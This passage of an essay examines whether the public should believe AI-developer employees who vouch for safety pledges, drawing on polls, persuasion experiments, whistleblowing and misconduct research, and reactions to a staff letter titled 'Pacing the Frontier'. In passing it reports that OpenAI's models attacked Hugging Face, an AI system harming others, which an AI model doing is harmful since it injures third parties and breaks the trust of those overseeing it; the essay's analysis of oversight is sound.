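The Anthropic employees whom thezvi quotes on the rewrite broadly defend it, some with regret. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, did not see it as "any kind of U-turn". Sam Bowman wrote that, sadly, Anthropic had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, but that the new commitments still carried weight. Thomas felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version, but considered the new one a substantial improvement and invited criticism of it. Karnofsky reports much discussion inside the company about whether the Roadmap will push it as hard as the old commitments did.

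These are the views of a few people who chose to speak, and two of them, Kaplan and Karnofsky, were defending decisions they had helped to make or explain. Their statements are poor evidence of what the company's thousands of other employees thought.

Outsiders have also become more sensitive to the word "committed". When Thomas wrote that the new policy committed Anthropic to assessing the risks of internal models, Habryka objected that the company had just shown how little the word meant. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", while thezvi preferred "intending". Another reader suggested "Anthropic's policy is to", which means that the company has formally adopted a rule, without implying that the rule is permanent. An employee who has read the complete Risk Reports could truthfully add that Anthropic has followed the rule so far.

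## Studies of whether people believe employees, and whether they are right to

Outsiders who believed Anthropic's employees about the pause turned out to be wrong. But one company's history can't show how often staff assurances mislead people or how many people they persuade. Belief and accuracy need separate evidence because an endorsement's accuracy doesn't determine whether people believe it.

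Nobody appears to have published an experiment or poll testing whether staff support makes people more likely to believe an AI developer's safety pledge, or to have measured how well staff opinion predicts which pledges developers keep. The closest evidence on belief comes from polls about trust in AI and from experiments on insiders in advertising and politics. The closest evidence on the accuracy of staff opinion comes from research on misconduct in other industries.

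### Whom the public trusts about AI

American voters seem reluctant to rely on developers' promises. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 62% of likely voters prefer government-led safety standards and 24% prefer company-led ones. The institute surveyed 1,007 people in June, nearly seven weeks before *Pacing the Frontier* came out, so the poll couldn't measure the letter's effect. Someone can also believe that a company means its pledge and still want the government to enforce it. About 70% of both Republicans and Democrats supported protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, which suggests that many voters think employees have something worth hearing.

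People may trust a developer's researchers more than its chief executive. Edelman, a public relations firm, polled about 1,000 people in each of five countries for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) and asked whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. In the United States, 53% trusted scientists or AI researchers and 27% trusted chief executives. The gap was similar in Britain and Germany but only four points in China, where more than 80% of people trusted both groups. A researcher at Anthropic might count as an "AI researcher", but Edelman's question did not mention employers, and many respondents may have pictured a professor.

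Edelman's poll also found that half of Americans with an employer trusted their own chief executive to tell the truth about generative AI, nearly twice the share of Americans who trusted chief executives in general. Employees may know their own bosses better, or they may feel loyal to them. Either way, staff at most companies probably think more highly of their leaders than the public does, so some praise from a developer's staff is unsurprising.

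The employer seems to matter when people look for advice on AI safety. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, found that the most trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody. The survey put AI companies' executives and engineers in a single category, so it can't show whether people trust the engineers more.

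Company executives and engineers did best among the 15% of adults who knew least about what AI can already do, who trusted them as much as researchers at universities and non-profits. Among the 24% who knew most, about a quarter trusted no one. Staff endorsements might therefore work best on the people least able to judge them, although the survey measured general trust, not reactions to endorsements.

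Pollsters have come closer to asking about pledges. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, with yes, no and not sure as the possible answers. It averaged the answers with those to two other questions to score trust in the AI industry. The safety question would suit an experiment on endorsements because it concerns what a company would do when safety and profits conflict.

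A company's actions might persuade more people than its employees' statements. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports a survey of 1,000 American adults on 18 August 2026, three weeks after *Pacing the Frontier*. Of those surveyed, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that someone could evaluate each model more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. No staff letter has yet produced a slowdown. People are often bad at predicting what would change their minds, though, and trusting a model is different from trusting a company's promise.

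Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the closest thing to an experiment with AI insiders as messengers. In late July, the research firm told focus groups that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and reported a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the attack.

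Engagious rewrote other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the comparison was not clean, and it did not report how many people took part. The insiders were also chief executives, whom few Americans trust on this subject. Still, the participants found a specific event more convincing than an insider's opinion. If people treat employees the same way, an engineer who describes a test the company skipped would persuade more people than one who signs a general statement of concern.

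### Experiments on insiders as messengers

When marketing researchers study employees as messengers, they often want to know whether the employees attract customers. *Drivers of Customer Engagement on LinkedIn* (2023) concludes that employees who act as spokespeople increase business customers' engagement with a company's brand, and suggests the employees' perceived credibility as one possible reason. But customers can engage with a post without believing it, so the result is weak evidence about whether employees make a promise more credible.

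A more relevant experiment studied greenwashing, in which companies mislead people about their effect on the environment. Participants saw either a genuine or a misleading environmental advertisement, shared by either the company or one of its employees. By itself, the choice of messenger made no difference to how easily the misleading claim deceived people. In another experiment, on AI's environmental impact, a message had about the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. These results suggest that an employee's endorsement may do little to make a company's claim more believable.

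Norbert Schwarz, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his co-authors ran three experiments on how good works affect a company's image. The good works improved the image when people thought the company's motives were sincere, had no effect when the motives were unclear, and damaged it when people thought the motives were insincere. People were particularly suspicious when the cause had an obvious benefit for the company and they had heard about the good works from the company itself. The company could overcome this suspicion by spending more on the good works than on advertising them.

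The experiments did not involve employees, but a developer that publicises its staff's praise resembles the suspicious case, because it has an obvious interest in the public trusting its safety work and the public hears of the praise from the company. Employees who publish an endorsement on their own might therefore be more convincing, as long as readers don't suspect that management arranged it.

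People also consider whether a message serves the interests of the person delivering it. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had students read arguments about the power of the courts, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. An employee who says that her company needs stricter rules similarly appears to argue against her own interest, unless readers think the rules would hurt the company's rivals more.

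Voters seem to make the same adjustment outside the laboratory. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011) found that voters in American presidential elections became more likely to support a candidate after a newspaper endorsed him, but that a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat moved them less than the same endorsement from a neutral or right-leaning paper. Newspapers are not insiders, and the study measured voting intentions, not trust in a promise. But if the public treats employees the same way, it will discount much of their praise for their employer.

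Generals are more like AI researchers, since the public knows they have information it lacks. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) told random groups of Americans that the country's top military officers supported or opposed sending troops abroad. The officers' support raised public support by about three percentage points, while their opposition lowered it by about seven. The public may have assumed that generals tend to favour missions they would lead, which would make their opposition more surprising. If the same pattern held for AI developers, staff criticism would move the public about twice as much as staff praise.

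However, Americans have long trusted the military more than most institutions, and they know what a general is but may not know what an alignment researcher does. The generals were also advising on a policy, so the experiment is a better guide to how people respond to a letter like *Pacing the Frontier* than to staff who vouch for a safety framework.

Petitions and walkouts are even harder to assess, because nobody appears to have tested whether a staff protest changes what outsiders believe about the company's promises. Experiments on politics at work have mostly tested how employees react when their company takes a public stand.

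A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show everyone the same safety pledge, randomly add a staff endorsement, an endorsement from the chief executive, a criticism from a former employee, or nothing, and ask whether the company would keep the pledge if keeping it were expensive. If 30% of people believed the pledge on its own and a staff endorsement raised this to 33%, as large an effect as that of the generals' support, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If criticism lowered belief by seven points, they would need only about 600. Most polls about AI survey 1,000 or 2,000 people in total, so they would probably miss an endorsement effect of that size even if they tested for it.

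### Reactions to *Pacing the Frontier*

The most complete record of outside reactions to a staff letter is for *Pacing the Frontier*, a request to the US government. None of those reactions shows that anyone came to trust a developer's own pledges more.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had published his probabilities for five ways that governments and companies might handle advanced AI. They were part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. When the letter appeared, he revised his probabilities and became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely, according to thezvi.

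Kokotajlo added that the numbers were only guesses, and that the change was "largely in response to today's news" but also reflected the previous two months. Those months included the Hugging Face attack and, as Axios reports, Anthropic's call in June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Nobody can tell from the revised numbers how much the letter contributed.

His revision also mixes two effects of the letter. The letter may have shown him that more insiders wanted a slowdown than he had thought, and it may have made a slowdown more likely by giving politicians a reason to act. Outsiders judging whether a company will keep its word need to separate these effects, because a letter can put useful pressure on a government without being evidence about the company.

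Thezvi said the letter noticeably raised his hopes, and called it strong evidence that support for avoiding catastrophe was wider than people had thought. He also took it to show that many staff at the leading companies expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are "terrified" of what might follow. The signatures are better evidence of wide support than of terror. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, for example, signed without believing that the current pace was dangerous.

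Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but found its wording too soft. The signatories opened by writing that AI could create a dramatically better future, but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a strange way to describe a dispute in which, by his account, some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation between 2% and 20% and others put it above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He welcomed the admissions that AI research might accelerate out of control and that society might need to buy time.

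Soares guessed that every company's communications team had fought over the wording. If so, the text reflects what employers would tolerate as well as what staff believed, and outsiders could underestimate how worried some signatories are. Thezvi agreed that a sentence about needing the option to "stop" would have been better, though he accepted the compromise.

Critics who were less worried about AI attacked the signatories' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web thought this charge stung because the signatories included people who set the pace. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Others said the biggest developers were trying to keep smaller rivals out, which The Next Web called "a charge, not a proven motive". The AI Daily Brief listed similar complaints,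 including accusations of virtue signalling, and thought they had merit, but was still encouraged that people were arguing about the subject at all.

Sinofsky's objection is more relevant to safety pledges than the praise was. The signatories answer that competition stops any one company from slowing down alone. An outsider who accepts this should also have less faith in a company's promise to halt alone, the kind of promise Anthropic withdrew in February. So the letter could reasonably lower people's trust in the developers' own pledges even if they believe everything in it.

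Commercial motives would also weaken the letter as evidence of concern. Notebookcheck presents the list of names as an answer to people who think warnings about AI are mostly marketing, because the signatories build the systems. But most of them also own shares in the companies, so their names alone can't settle the matter. Their individual comments are a better reply, because a company that wanted to protect its market position had little reason to want a Google employee to write that Google was contributing to a race towards catastrophe.

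Some readers cared more about whether the letter would work than about what it proved. One of thezvi's readers argued that staff letters succeed when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and expected this one to have little effect on government policy. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because officials know they are not experts and can use a credible public signal to justify acting. The Next Web reported that Congressman Ted Lieu had tied the letter to a proposed bill on an AI "kill switch".

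Nearly all of these people already had firm opinions about AI, so their reactions are a poor guide to the public's. Most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not even heard of the Hugging Face attack, so many Americans have probably never heard of the letter.

### What employees' reviews reveal about misconduct

Whether outsiders should believe staff depends partly on how much staff know about their company's misconduct. Campbell and Shang (2022) studied this in *Tone at the Bottom* using anonymous reviews of employers on Glassdoor. They built a score from wording that distinguished companies with a lot of recorded misconduct from those with little. The score improved predictions of misconduct in data they had not used to build it, even after accounting for company size, performance, industry, press coverage and previous violations. It also predicted later whistleblower complaints.

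The reviews contained information that the companies' Glassdoor ratings did not. A rating reduces an employee's views to a single number, and a signature similarly records only agreement. If the same is true of AI developers, outsiders will learn more from signatories' comments than from the number of signatures.

Campbell and Shang argue that knowledge of misconduct, and of the culture that leads to it, is probably widespread among a company's employees. This seems right for a company that cheats its customers or ignores safety rules in its warehouses. It is less likely to hold for a developer that skips a test for biological weapons risks, which perhaps a few dozen people would know about. More employees may see the culture behind the breach, since recruiters and engineers might all notice that managers mock the safety team or that launch dates never move.

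A similar score would be hard to build for AI developers. Campbell and Shang needed many companies and many recorded violations to learn which words predicted violations. Only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, and authorities have established few breaches of them. Words that predict violations at a bank or a retailer might not do so at an AI company.

Employees also seem to be better at warning than at reassuring. *What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2020) used Glassdoor data on whether employees expected their company's business to improve, stay the same or get worse over the next six months. The average answer helped predict the company's later financial performance, and predicted bad news more strongly than good. It was also more informative when it came from a larger, more varied and better-informed group of employees. This supports the earlier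 argument that fifty signatories who attended the same briefing provide less evidence than a few who know different things.

Employees' views of their leaders' honesty can also be informative when the company's own statements are not. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) found that the values large American companies advertised on their websites had no relation to their performance, but that companies performed better if employees considered top managers trustworthy and ethical. The employees' opinions came from surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, in which staff say whether management's actions match its words.

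Guiso and colleagues compared employees' answers about their leaders' honesty with company profits and market value. Those answers cover almost exactly what an outsider wants to know about a developer's safety pledges, but a company can be profitable while breaking promises to the public. Companies also take part in these surveys partly to win a place on a list of good employers, which gives staff a reason to answer generously. And successful companies may have happier employees, who then think better of their managers. The result still suggests that asking staff about their leaders' honesty is more useful than reading the company's list of values.

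### What internal complaints mean

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more internal reports from employees went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines and settlements. An outsider might assume that a company with many internal complaints is worse than one with few. The study used more than a million reports that employees had made through the systems of NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines and other reporting channels for companies.

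In an article about the research, they compared companies whose number of reports differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that receives more reports than five out of six others. Over three years, the company with more reports had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

This may be because managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before it reaches court. Employees are also more likely to use a hotline if they expect someone to act on their report and don't expect to be punished, so many reports may be a sign of a healthy culture. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and the researchers could not run an experiment to find out which explanation is right.

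Stubben and Welch's result makes a lack of complaints at AI developers less reassuring, since staff may not trust the reporting channel. A high number of reports in California's yearly figures could be a worse sign than a high number of internal reports, because some employees may have gone to the state after their company ignored them. Outsiders would need each developer's internal numbers to apply the result, and the leading developers don't publish them regularly.

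The finding is also about the frequency of reports. A hotline at a large company may receive hundreds of reports a year about harassment, expenses and theft, and a trend can be meaningful. An AI developer might make only a few important decisions about dangerous models in a year, so a single report that it had ignored a test result would matter far more than a 10% rise in total complaints.

### Who exposes fraud

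Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Journalists and industry-specific regulators also exposed a substantial share, and no group exposed a majority.

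In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This gives some support to the New York City bill that would give AI whistleblowers part of any fine, although health care differs from other industries in other ways too.

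The 17% figure covers only frauds that someone discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by the same three researchers, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The researchers based this on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its former clients came under much closer scrutiny. That scrutiny showed how much fraud people find when they look hard.

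Together, the two results give a rough estimate of how much an outsider can infer from employees' silence. If a third of frauds come to light, and employees expose 17% of those, then employees expose about 6% of all frauds. An outsider who thinks a company is 50% likely to be honest should then raise that estimate only to about 51.5% if no employee has spoken out. Using the health care figure would raise it only to about 54%. The calculation is crude because the two studies define fraud differently, but it would have to be far off for silence to be strong evidence of honesty.

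AI developers differ from these companies in ways that could push the figure in either direction. Their staff are in great demand, so a whistleblower can find another job more easily than a whistleblowing accountant can. Journalists follow the companies closely, and many staff joined because they cared about safety. On the other hand, accounting fraud is a crime with victims who can sue, and investigators know what evidence to look for. A developer may break a safety pledge without breaking any law or hurting anyone. For example, OpenAI reportedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power, but this was not fraud, so research like Dyck and colleagues' would not have included it.

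### Promises about events that have not happened

Nearly all of this research concerns what companies had already done or were doing when employees wrote about it. Staff at AI developers are in a similar position when they say whether the company ran its tests, funded its safety team or let people raise concerns. On these subjects, the research gives outsiders good reason to take employees seriously, particularly when they report problems.

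Employees who vouch for a promise about future models are often forecasting much further ahead than the Glassdoor reviewers, who could see the orders, budgets and products that would shape the next six months. A promise to halt development may be tested years later, when the company has different leaders and competitors.

People also tend to be too optimistic about their own good behaviour. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students whether they would buy a flower at a coming charity sale. The students predicted that only 56% of their peers would buy one, but 83% said they would themselves. In fact 43% did, so the students predicted other people's behaviour much better than their own.

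Buying a flower costs about a dollar and is a personal choice, so it is only loosely comparable to a company's decision to delay a model. But employees who identify with their company may see its future decisions as they see their own, and so overestimate its willingness to make sacrifices. In that case, outsiders who rely on how companies usually behave when a promise becomes expensive may forecast better than insiders who know the people involved. Evan Hubinger's prediction that the scaling policy might force Anthropic to pause would fit this pattern, although he called it only a substantial chance.

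Even accurate knowledge of what staff believe may not help much if the leaders disagree with them. The Next Web reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival developers for discourse he called "overwhelmingly filled with doom". An outsider trying to predict Meta's next decision would have done better to listen to Zuckerberg. Glassdoor reviews have less of this weakness, because misconduct often happens among the employees who write them.

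Outsiders can still learn something about how a company will act from how it has handled smaller promises that have already come due. Staff can report whether it delayed a launch to finish a test, or whether managers asked to change a threshold once a model came close to it. Such reports are closer to the evidence in the research on misconduct than general assurances are. They do not show how the company will behave when billions of dollars are at stake, but a company that bends its rules to avoid a short delay is unlikely to follow them when the delay would be much longer.

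The balance also shifts as models reach the thresholds, as Astra did at OpenAI. If employees who worked on Astra reported anonymously whether its safeguards were in place on time, outsiders could compare their answers with the company's later record. This would show for the first time how well an AI developer's staff predict what it will do.
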